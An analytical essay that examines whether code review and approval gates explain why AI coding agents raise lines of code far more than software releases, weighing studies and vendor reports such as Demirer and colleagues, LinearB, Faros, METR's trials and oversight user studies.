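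The figures for code and releases also come from different samples. The release estimate leaves out everyone without a release in the eleven weeks before adoption, because a percentage change from zero is undefined. For interactive agents, the commit estimate covers about 121,000 adoptions and the release estimate about 14,000. People who already publish releases are probably more active than average, and more active developers gain less from agents, so some of the fall from one row of the table to the next may come from the change of sample. Calculating every row for only those 14,000 adoptions would show how much.

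A release on GitHub is a numbered version of a project, usually with notes on what has changed. Each week, Demirer and colleagues take the repositories a developer has worked on in the past twelve weeks and count how many published a release. The count doesn't measure how much each release contains. A project that publishes a version every month has twelve releases a year whether its developers add ten features or fifty, so extra features can reach users without raising the count. The count also leaves out websites and online services that put changes live without announcing a version.

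A 20% rise in releases therefore means that projects published new versions only somewhat more often, not that the other code went to waste. Some effects may also come later than week 30. The rise in releases built up gradually after adoption, and Quartz notes that code may ship weeks or months after somebody writes it.

### More apps, but no more use

App store data provide a separate check because they show when a new program is released and roughly how many people use it. Demirer and colleagues collected monthly data from four app stores.

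| Store | New programs per month before agents | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 (April 2026) |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025), after years of decline | about 60,000 (mid-2026) |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 (mid-2026) |

The number of new projects did not accelerate on the fourth, SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. These figures are totals over time with no comparison group, so other causes could have contributed. On the Chrome store, the growth began in 2024, before agents were common.

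Total use of the new programs did not rise. The combined ratings or downloads of each month's new programs, counted over their first three months, stayed roughly level on the Apple and Google stores and continued an earlier decline on Chrome's. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

Data from Demirer and colleagues support the conclusion that the additional apps drew little additional use in their first three months. The apps may be worse, or people may not have discovered them. A company could remove every approval gate and still have this problem. Demirer and colleagues also conclude that the extra apps did not help people find programs that suit them better, because a larger share of the apps had almost no users. That doesn't follow, because if the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings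 falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps still reach ten ratings.

### The weak-link explanation

Economists call a step that limits a whole production process a weak link. If a restaurant buys an oven that bakes ten times as many pizzas but keeps the same two waiters, it will not serve ten times as many guests. The restaurant gains more if the oven can also do some of the waiters' work.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a producer who wants to keep costs low will raise the ratio of one input to another when the first becomes 1% cheaper relative to the second. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at high values, one can replace the other almost completely. Demirer and colleagues arrive at 0.25 for software, so if the output of earlier stages became 10% cheaper relative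 to human effort, a producer would use only about 2.5% more of it per unit of human effort.

In their model, the output of each stage combines what comes from the stage before with the effort people (or tools) put in at that stage:

output = [w × (earlier output)^ρ + (1 − w) × (effort)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here w is the weight on the earlier output and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. With σ at 0.25, the exponent ρ is −3.

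An illustration with equal weights shows what the exponent does. Set both inputs to 1 at the start, so that output is also 1. An agent now multiplies the code by 8.4, about the same as a 741% increase, while human effort stays at 1. Since 8.4 to the power of −3 is about 0.0017, the calculation is:

output = [0.5 × 0.0017 + 0.5 × 1]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

Output rises by 26%, to 1.26. With unlimited code, the first term would disappear, but output would still be 1.26. If people also doubled their effort, output would almost double, to 2.51. Once code is plentiful, nearly all further growth has to come from human effort.

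Demirer and colleagues give the earlier output a weight of 0.75 and effort a weight of 0.25. They chose the weights and the elasticity to fit the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. They start from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code and apply the formula five times, using each stage's result as the input for the next.

| Stage | Model | Measured |
|---|---|---|
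| Files | +54% | +51% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% |
| Pull requests | +19% | +11% |
| Repositories | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% |

With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%, because each of the five stages reduces the gain. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which the researchers take as a sign that agents also help with later work, such as summarising changes for a reviewer. If so, the gap between code and releases should narrow as agents do more of this later work.

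The model fits well, but the fit is weaker evidence than it looks because the model has only five results to match and two numbers that can be adjusted to match them. The model also assumes that the effort people put in at each stage stayed fixed, and the data contain no measure of that effort. Demirer and colleagues describe the model as highly stylised and the exercise as suggestive.

Part of the steep fall from lines of code to releases may also come from how the researchers measure output. After developers adopted Docker, which writes no code, lines of code rose by 183%, commits by 23% and releases by 12%, much the same pattern as for autocomplete. Weekly lines of code vary enormously, and averaging percentage changes exaggerates rises from a low starting point. If the lines-of-code figure for AI tools is too high, the fitted elasticity of 0.25 is too low, and people and AI can replace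 each other more easily than estimated.

### How much of the gap can approval explain

*Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), an article from the software vendor Hyrax, presents the study's 741% and 20% figures as confirmation that review is what holds software back.

With interactive agents, most of the fall in growth between writing code and releasing it happened before anyone asked for approval, which suggests that approval isn't the main cause. The study counts a pull request when a developer opens it, before a colleague can approve or reject it. Lines of code grew by a factor of 8.4, pull requests by a factor of 1.66 and releases by a factor of 1.20. With autocomplete, pull requests rose by 11% and releases by 10%, so almost nothing was lost after pull requests were opened.

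As a rough upper estimate, removing approval would raise releases by about 38%. This makes the extreme assumption that approval caused the entire fall from 1.66 to 1.20, and also assumes that releases would rise in proportion to pull requests. A 38% increase would be large, but it is a small part of the gap between 741% and 20%.

Except for the work of autonomous agents, the researchers collected commits only from a project's main branch, the shared version that others build on. That code had already passed whatever approval the project requires, or its author had added it without any. Slow review may have kept the amount of merged code from growing even faster, but it cannot explain why so much merged code led to so few additional releases. From 2025, the number of merged pull requests across GitHub also climbed well above its earlier trend, so the people who approve changes let through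 far more than before.

Approval could still have effects that this comparison misses. Developers who expect a long wait may put more into each pull request or not open one at all, and that loss would occur before a pull request is opened. Chen and Stratton found longer review times at firms, where approval rules are often stricter than in public projects. The study by Demirer and colleagues leaves out software that companies keep private.

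"Review" also covers both a developer's own reading of what an agent has written and approval by someone else. In the model, an agent's output is useful only after a person has checked it. If an agent writes 50 units of code and a person can check 10 an hour, three hours of checking yield 30 usable units, and a faster agent adds nothing. But this checking includes the developer's own reading, which would be necessary even if nobody else had to approve the code. The researchers did not estimate how much checking the agents' output needs, so the elasticity of 0.25 does not isolate the effect of approval.

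Much of the remaining human work is deciding what to build, making the parts work together, testing the whole product and choosing a release date, rather than checking. Demirer told Eastwood that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people do because AI is not good at them. He suggests using AI to cut red tape around approvals, flesh out prototypes and summarise meetings.

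A more direct test would compare projects that require an approving review before each merge with projects that do not. GitHub lets projects set this rule. If code grew far more than releases in both groups, approval could not be the main reason for the gap.

### Approved changes that wait for a release

Contrary to Hyrax, Octopus Deploy argues that review is not the bottleneck for the vast majority of teams, because by its figures 92% release changes in batches and 8% release each change on its own. It asks teams to count the changes that have passed review but that users cannot yet use. The larger this number, it argues, the less likely coding or review is the constraint.

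Octopus Deploy's 8% and 92% figures are weak evidence. It sells deployment software, so it gains if companies decide that deployment is their problem. It gives no source for the figures and does not state how many teams they cover or what counts as a batch.

Even if the figures were right, a queue of approved changes awaiting release would not show that review isn't the constraint. Suppose a team releases every two weeks and its reviewers approve 10 changes a week. Just before each release, 20 approved changes are waiting, so by Octopus Deploy's test review is not the constraint. But if developers have more changes ready and the reviewers start approving 15 a week, each release will contain 30 changes instead of 20, which means review was limiting the team's output. The waiting changes would point to a later constraint only if some were left over after each release and that backlog kept growing.

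Faster review also brings changes to users sooner, even when releases follow a fixed schedule. If releases are fourteen days apart and review takes one day less, about one in fourteen changes goes out one release earlier and reaches users fourteen days sooner. The rest go out in the same release as before, so changes reach users one day sooner on average.

Octopus Deploy makes a stronger point when it says that studies of review rarely follow a change until it reaches users. Chen and Stratton, for example, measure review time only up to the merge. If a change then waits a month for a release, 3.45 extra days of review are a small part of the total delay. But the objection does not apply to the company that He and colleagues studied, which releases every merged change automatically.

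Later bottlenecks can also be approval steps. Octopus Deploy attributes batches to manual checks, the lack of an easy way to deploy, and meetings of a change approval board, which has to agree before a change goes live. An O'Reilly article lists product decisions, infrastructure, release processes, design reviews and compliance as obstacles, and the last two often require someone to sign off. A company that measures only the wait for code review can therefore underestimate how much approval slows its releases.

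Automated tests can also hold up a change. CircleCI sells a service that builds and tests code whenever a developer submits it. According to O'Reilly, the company analysed 28 million of these runs and found that the number of runs had risen by 59%, while activity on the main branch had fallen by 7% for the median team. The share of builds that succeeded fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years.

The 59% and the 7% may describe different teams. If the first figure covers all runs together, a few very active teams could account for most of the rise while the typical team changed little. Activity on the main branch is also not the same as delivery to users. But with nearly three in ten builds failing, developers have to find and fix many faults before a change can proceed, and quicker approval would not save them that work.

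## Whether agents' pull requests wait longer for review

Chen and Stratton measured review time for all of a firm's pull requests together, so the 49% rise they found doesn't show whether agents' changes wait longer than people's. LinearB reports that agents' pull requests wait more than five times as long. In studies of public projects on GitHub, by contrast, reviewers often get to an agent's pull request within a few hours, and projects merge most of what agents submit.

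### LinearB's fivefold wait

LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) covers 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams. It distinguishes between pull requests that an agent wrote and opened on its own, AI-assisted ones (where a developer used AI tools but stayed in charge), and unassisted ones. The figures in the table are 75th percentiles.

| | Unassisted | AI-assisted | Agent-opened |
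|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup time | 3 h 21 min | 8 h 16 min | 17 h 35 min |
| Review time after pickup | 4 h 12 min | 3 h 14 min | 6 h 22 min |
| Lines changed | 157 | 408 | 293 |

Teams merged 32.7% of the agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of the manual ones.

Most of the difference in time arises before anyone starts reviewing. At the 75th percentile, agents' pull requests wait about 14 hours longer for a reviewer than unassisted ones, then spend about 2 hours longer in review. Once reviewers start, they are faster only with AI-assisted pull requests, by 23%, according to the published table. But LinearB claims on a web page promoting the findings that they are twice as fast with AI pull requests.

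LinearB suggests that agents' pull requests wait a long time because they are larger than unassisted ones, companies often give agents low-priority work, and many of the requests have no owner who presses a colleague to review them.

Size alone can't explain why agents' pull requests wait longer. AI-assisted pull requests are larger than agents' at the 75th percentile and slightly larger at the median (96 lines against 89), yet reviewers start on them in less than half the time. This fits the explanation about ownership, because an AI-assisted change has a developer who wants to finish it. It also fits the explanation about low priority, because developers probably keep the urgent work for themselves. In that case, much of the wait does the company very little harm.

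LinearB also compares pull requests from different authors and teams, for different tasks. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled pull requests took only about 20% longer in review than others by the same author. Much of LinearB's far larger gap may reflect differences in who asked for the change and what it was for.

### How much delay agents' pull requests add

LinearB's second set of figures, in *The AI engineering productivity gap* (2026), covers 2.7 million pull requests by 83,000 developers at 253 organisations between February and May 2026. It includes merge rates for agents' pull requests but no waiting times. The Finnish trade site ETN combined the two sets and attributed the fivefold wait to the 2.7 million pull requests. A LinearB press release from November presents the two sets separately.

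In the newer data, the best tenth of organisations merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of those that people wrote without AI. LinearB uses 37% as the lower limit for the top 60% of organisations, so the other 40% merged a smaller share, though ETN gives 37% as the rate at weaker organisations.

In the earlier data, the cut-off was 71% for the best tenth of organisations and 42% for the top 60%. The best organisations may have learned to use agents better while others fell further behind, but the samples differ too much to be sure.

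Agents still open few pull requests. At the 90th percentile of organisations, their share is only 4.7% of all pull requests, while the 90th percentile for AI-assisted ones is 54%. If an organisation had both these shares, and the gaps in pickup time at the 75th percentile applied to every pull request, agents' pull requests would add roughly 40 minutes to its average wait and AI-assisted ones roughly 2 hours 40 minutes. The AI-assisted ones would add four times as much, despite the fivefold wait for agents' pull requests, because there are so many more of them.

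### Slower review on teams that use more AI

Faros, another company that sells engineering analytics, compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* summarises 2025 results from more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. Developers on teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests, and review time rose by 91%.

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) repeats the analysis with 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams. This time, merged pull requests per developer rose by only 16%, while the median review took about five times as long. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* splits the delay into the median time to a first review, which rose by 156.6%, and the median time in review, which rose by 441.5%.

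These figures provide almost no evidence of how long agents' own pull requests wait, because agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in the 2026 data. They show what happened on teams whose developers used AI tools more. That may be why the review itself lengthened most on Faros's teams, whereas agents' changes in LinearB's comparison mainly wait for someone to start reviewing.

Faros has no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed the same. Since AI use rose almost everywhere, the quarters when a team used AI most are mostly its later ones, and a reorganisation or a harder project during that time would be counted as an effect of AI. Faros also publishes only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so readers don't see which ones stayed flat. It warns that its two reports cover different samples, so the increase from 91% to more than 400%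 isn't a trend.

Faros's 441.5% increase is about nine times Chen and Stratton's 49%, but it could represent less added time. If the median review initially took 1 hour, a 441.5% increase would add about 4.4 hours, whereas Chen and Stratton's average grew by almost three and a half days.

### Merges without any review

Faros also reports that "31.3% more PRs" merged without any review. This figure is a relative increase, not the share of pull requests that went unreviewed.

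The wording could mean that either the number or the share of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. Suppose a team used to merge 100 pull requests a month, 20 of them without review, and now merges 116. If the number rose by 31.3%, about 26 are now unreviewed, or 23% of the total. If the share rose by 31.3%, it went from 20% to 26%. The first case is only slightly worse than before, because just over half of the increase comes from the team merging more pull requests.

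Merging without review is normal in much of public GitHub. CodePulse's *New Study* (2026), a press release from another analytics vendor, covers 802,979 merged pull requests from 2025. Only 14.6% had an approval, a request for changes or a review comment, and 71% were merged by their own authors. Among changes of more than 1,000 lines, 90% had no formal review.

These pull requests came from 262,212 repositories, about three each, so many of the projects probably have no second active developer to review the code. Larger projects can be much stricter. In Google's public repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, 86% of pull requests received a formal review.

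### Agents on public GitHub

Two studies from 2026 count how many pull requests by agents were merged in public projects. Kraishan followed 33,596 of them from December 2024 to July 2025, along with 4,027 by people. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, examined 9,428 pull requests by agents in 489 popular Python projects, up to November 2025. The merge rates below are calculated from both studies' published counts. The figures for pull request size and waiting time come from Kraishan.

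| Agent | Merged (Kraishan) | Merged (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) | Median lines changed | Median wait for first human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 90% | 63 | 1–4 hours |
| Cursor | 65% | 54% | 96 | 1–4 hours |
| Claude Code | 59% | 76% | 495 | 12.6 hours |
| Devin | 54% | 38% | 61 | 1–4 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 69% | 76 | 1–4 hours |

The two studies' merge rates for the same agent differ by up to 26 percentage points. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues include only closed pull requests, not those still waiting, and the two studies cover different projects and months. A merge rate for any of these agents therefore means little without a description of the sample.

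Codex raises the overall merge rate for agents' pull requests. In Kraishan's data, projects merged 76% of people's pull requests and 71% of agents', but Codex opened 65% of the agents' pull requests, and without it the agents' rate falls to 51%. In the data of Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, excluding Codex lowers the agents' rate from 77% to 55%. A company that mostly uses another agent should therefore not expect Codex's merge rate.

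Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first human review. Kraishan considers their size a plausible reason. Their median size was 495 changed lines, five to eight times the medians for the other agents, compared with 52 for people. Size may well matter here, although it can't explain the order of the groups in LinearB's data. The sample also included only 459 Claude Code pull requests, and Claude Code's users may have given it different work.

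The waiting times cover only pull requests with review records, which make up 51% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5% of Codex's. If a missing record means that nobody reviewed the change, projects merged at least 77% of Codex's pull requests without a review. Codex's short median wait would then apply only to the small minority that were reviewed.

Neither study fairly compares how long agents' and people's pull requests wait. Kraishan has review records for agents only. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared the time to integration for only merged pull requests, 2,275 from agents and 2,275 from people. They also compared size and the amount of collaboration, and concluded that most of the differences between the two groups were small in practical terms.

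### One developer as requester and reviewer

Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou at Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agents' pull requests from May to July 2025 by who reviewed the change and who added commits to it. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports that in 78.9% of cases a single developer read the agent's code, repaired it where necessary and merged it. The share rises to nearly 90% when it includes cases where one person reviewed the code and left it unchanged.

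That developer is often the person who asked for the change, according to Help Net Security's description of how maintainers work. But the sorting is based on reviewers and commits, which don't prove who gave the agent its task. If it was the same person, the wait for a reviewer can be very short, because the reviewer is expecting the result and may still be at the keyboard. Many companies require approval from somebody else, who has other work and didn't ask for the change.

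Raida and Hou found that projects merged 81.2% of the agents' pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled. But the first group was mostly new features and the second mostly repairs, so the similar rates don't show that a second person makes no difference. The study also did not measure later defects, which a second reviewer might have prevented.

Even the busiest small teams, with more than 30 agent pull requests in three months, mostly used only one reviewer. The median repository had only one or two in that time. At that rate, reviewers are unlikely to be overloaded, so quick merges on public GitHub are poor evidence of what would happen at a company where agents submit changes every day.

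### How agents can merge faster and still wait longer

The same pull requests can make agents look much faster or much slower than people, depending on the measure. In an invented example, agents and people each open 100 pull requests. Reviewers pick up 60 of the agents' after half an hour and merge them half an hour later. The other 40 wait two days before a reviewer looks at them and closes them without merging. Reviewers pick up all of the people's after 3 hours and merge 90 of them 3 hours later. Merged pull requests therefore take 1 hour from opening to merging for agents and 6 hours for people, but the average wait for review across all pull requests is 19.5 hours for agents and 3 hours for people.

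| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Median pickup time | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
| Pickup time at the 75th percentile | 48 hours | 3 hours |
| Average time to merge, merged pull requests only | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Share merged | 60% | 90% |

A researcher who measured the average time to merge would conclude that agents' pull requests get through six times as fast as people's, while an analytics company that reported the 75th percentile of pickup time would conclude that they wait sixteen times as long. Both calculations are correct, but the average time to merge leaves out the 40 pull requests that waited longest, and they barely affect the median pickup time.

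Something similar probably explains part of the real conflict. LinearB reports 75th percentiles and Kraishan reports medians. In LinearB's data, only about a third of agents' pull requests merge within 30 days, so any average time to merge would leave out most of them.

LinearB and the researchers may also define an agent's pull request differently. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified Devin's pull requests by the bot account that opened them; Codex's, Copilot's and Cursor's by the branch name; and Claude Code's by a credit line in the description. The branch name or credit line remains even when a developer checks the agent's change and opens the pull request personally, which LinearB would probably call AI-assisted. Devin's pull requests match LinearB's definition of an agent's most clearly, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' merge rate for them, 38%, is close to LinearB's 33% for agents.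 But Kraishan's merge rate for Devin is 54%, so definitions can't fully explain why the researchers' rates differ from LinearB's.

A merge rate can be low even when developers get what they want. For example, a developer might give the same task to three agents and merge only the best result, leaving the other two pull requests unmerged. LinearB's 30-day merge rate doesn't separate these discarded attempts from faulty changes that a reviewer rejected or useful ones that everyone forgot.

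For a company that requires a second person's approval, I think LinearB's figures are the better guide to what happens to agents' pull requests when nobody takes responsibility for them, but they don't reliably show how long a requester who follows up on the agent's work would wait. Such neglect isn't inevitable, since LinearB mentions one organisation that used Devin very heavily and merged its changes almost as often as people's.

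A fairer comparison would include every pull request that agents and people opened, even those never reviewed, and record what share of each group had received a human review after an hour, a day and a week. Researchers could then compare agents' pull requests that were reviewed by the person who requested them with those that had to wait for someone else.

### What developers say about the queue

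Surveys can show whether reviewers feel the extra load, but not how many hours it adds. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) describes a November survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Code review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery for 45% of respondents. Another question asked about review cycles since the adoption of AI, and 38% said they had slowed while 25% said they had sped up.

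CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells automated code review and benefits if companies worry about review capacity. The 25% who reported faster reviews are more interesting because their answers don't help the sponsor's case, and they are too large a group to ignore. AI may well shorten the review queue at some companies and lengthen it at others.

In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Those reviews may not be close, since Kerner reports that 58% understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and that 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, says the company has dropped human review for most of its low-risk changes.

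Respondents also considered who would be responsible if one agent wrote a change, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it. 48% named the person who requested the change, and 14% named the person who approved it. If companies held the requester responsible from the start, every agent's pull request would have someone with a reason to get it reviewed.

The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* covered one large multinational software company, where the researchers had first interviewed 24 developers. Developers there also said that some authors take too little care of their AI-assisted pull requests and that this adds to reviewers' work. So a pull request's human author may not actively look after it.

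The reviewer's task has also changed. Of 322 respondents, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent, and 56% said they now spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem. More respondents agreed than disagreed that authors discuss the design with them less before submitting. Reviewers may therefore have to settle design questions during the review that the team used to settle before anyone wrote code. That takes longer than looking for small mistakes and could make reviewers reluctant to start.

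About 9% of the developers who received the survey answered it, so people with strong views on code review may be overrepresented. Respondents said the most helpful strategies included moving work from reviewers back to authors, such as having authors check a change before submitting it. This would help most where reviewers spend their time on avoidable faults.

It would help less where a pull request arrives when nobody is available to review it. LinearB reports that its customer Kraken traced slow reviews to time zones and reviewer availability, not to large changes. Kraken then cut its 90th-percentile review time by more than half in four months. This is a vendor's account of one customer, and it doesn't separate agents' pull requests from people's.

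## What controlled trials show about time spent checking AI output

To measure how long people spend checking a change, researchers have recorded developers at work, because pull-request records show only how long the change waits. Some of these studies are trials that randomly assign who may use AI and when.

### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-known trial comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now several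 generations old.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025, not today's agents. Still, because these developers misjudged their own speed, there is good reason to be careful with surveys that ask developers how much AI or approval affects their pace.

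Becker and colleagues also labelled what developers were doing in screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. In 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, and spent a smaller share of their time than usual writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

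The share of time spent checking AI output was probably higher than 9%, because testing and debugging had a separate label. Time a developer spent running the AI's code to see whether it worked might not have counted toward the 9%.

An older study of GitHub Copilot found that programmers spent a larger share of their time checking AI output than in METR's trial. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) divided the sessions of 21 programmers into short segments and labelled each by activity. The programmers spent 22.4% of their time verifying suggestions, according to *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025). Copilot then only suggested code as people typed, so they had to judge many small pieces. METR's trial also defined checking differently, so its lower figure doesn't show that checking became quicker.

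### Why the 19% is not the cost of an approval gate

In METR's trial, another developer typically reviewed the pull request before it was merged, whether or not AI was used, so the trial can't show how much time that review adds. The developers also reported only their own working time, which leaves out the reviewer's hours and any days a pull request may have waited for review. After the review, developers spent an average of 15 more minutes on tasks with AI and 9 more on tasks without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

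Cursor had a small approval step: it showed developers the AI's edits to accept or reject. But this step applied whenever developers used Cursor's AI to edit code, and the trial had no group that used the same AI without it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) also notes that the agent in the trial had limited capabilities and that developers used it interactively, not autonomously.

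Even without checking or waiting, AI would probably not have saved these developers time. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 with it. About 11 of those minutes are spent reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 5 waiting for it, which leaves 103. This calculation is rough because the shares of time spent on each activity come from only some of the tasks.

Most of the 11 minutes were also well spent. The developers rejected more than half of what the AI suggested, whereas Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts. Because the developers' projects had strict standards and they were submitting the code under their own names, they would have had to read it whether or not the tool asked for approval.

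### Why the follow-up gave an unreliable answer

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). A minus sign in the table means tasks took less time with AI.

| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
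| Follow-up, developers from the first trial | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, so the follow-up doesn't show that AI saved time. METR still thinks that developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates are probably too low.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

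A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer submits only one of the tasks that AI speeds up and all five that it doesn't, the trial will show a saving of about 8%.

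Agents also made time harder to measure, because some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran and then struggled to say how long the original task had taken.

METR has since turned to other methods. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. Their retrospective estimates were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, analyzed Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of researchers at Anthropic.

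Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, though he notes that others at METR disagree. The assumption is doubtful because little of the extra code in the study by Demirer and colleagues turned into releases. Neither the survey nor Kwa's calculation separates the effect of approval from the effect of AI.

### Less human time, but no faster finish

Chen and colleagues compared two tools that need different amounts of human involvement. In April and May 2025, 20 participants, mostly students, solved one programming task with GitHub Copilot and a similar one with OpenHands, a coding agent. They had 40 minutes for each task. All used Copilot regularly, and none had used an agent before.

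| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| Human time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The agent halved the time developers had to spend on the work, but the work took about as long from start to finish. A company that measured only total time would have seen no benefit, even though developers had 15 minutes free for something else. Not everyone used that time, and one participant complained of "just kind of sitting there".

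The times come from very few people, 5 (25% of 20) in one case and 12 (60%) in the other. They also exclude everyone who failed, many of whom may have used all 40 minutes. Three of the four researchers have ties to All Hands AI, the company that develops OpenHands.

OpenHands and Copilot differ in much more than how often they need a person. OpenHands could install the software a task required, while one participant using Copilot spent about eight minutes installing it by hand. The study is good evidence that an agent can save human time, but because of these other differences, it doesn't show how much of the saving came from fewer interruptions.

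Developers also choose how closely to work with the same agent. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes a study of 19 developers who used Cursor on 33 issues. Some handed over the whole task, while others split it into parts and worked through them with the agent. These approaches were not randomly assigned, so a difference in results could come from the developers or the issues rather than the approach.

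### When an extra stop saves time

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) varied how often the same agent stopped, though it was not a coding agent. Their 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. In one condition, participants checked its work only at the end. In the other, they also checked it at intermediate points chosen by a mathematical model.

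Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the extra stops and 265 seconds without them, a reduction of 13.5%. Participants spent more time confirming, but they found mistakes sooner and the agent had less work to redo. The extra stops shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it went wrong late.

The reasoning behind the model fits in one line if we leave out the time needed to find and explain a mistake. A stop saves time if

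p × w > c

where p is the chance that the agent has already gone wrong, w is the time it would waste by carrying on, and c is the time the stop takes. In an invented example, a task has ten steps of 20 seconds each, and a check halfway takes 10 seconds. Catching a mistake there saves the agent from doing the last five steps twice, so w is 100 seconds.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance of a mistake by halfway | Expected saving | Cost of the stop |
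|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 41 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 98% | 10% | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 99% | 5% | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |

Zhou and colleagues' result depends on an agent that often fails. They set the success rate per step between 87.5% and 93%, and the agent made a mistake in every pair of trials they compared. With an agent that usually succeeds, the same stops could easily slow the work down.

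Their participants were also sitting in front of the screen. If a user needs 60 seconds to notice the request, as in the first section's example, the halfway check takes 70 seconds and no longer saves time, even at 90%. A permission prompt may also appear before there is any finished work to check.

The formula counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo whatever went wrong, but an agent can't restore a deleted database that has no backup. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could always stop before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

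### Faster checks can miss as many errors

Pausing an agent for approval helps only if the person finds the mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking the work of a computer-use agent. When participants saw the usual long list of steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident. It had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so measuring only checking time would have made the display look better than it was.

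In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants Python tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the automatic pre-merge checks missed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident, in some cases because they ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem.

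This makes it risky to measure the quality of approval by asking people how carefully they looked. It also suggests that human reviewers add least on changes that pass every automatic test but still contain a fault, which is where a company might most want them.

### A trial that would isolate the cost of prompts

To measure how much permission prompts alone slow developers down, researchers would give them the same kinds of tasks and the same agent, with an identical model and instructions, and switch the prompts on or off at random. Auto mode would not work as the condition without prompts, because it also changes the agent's instructions. The agent could instead run in bypass mode inside an isolated environment, with the prompts as the only difference.

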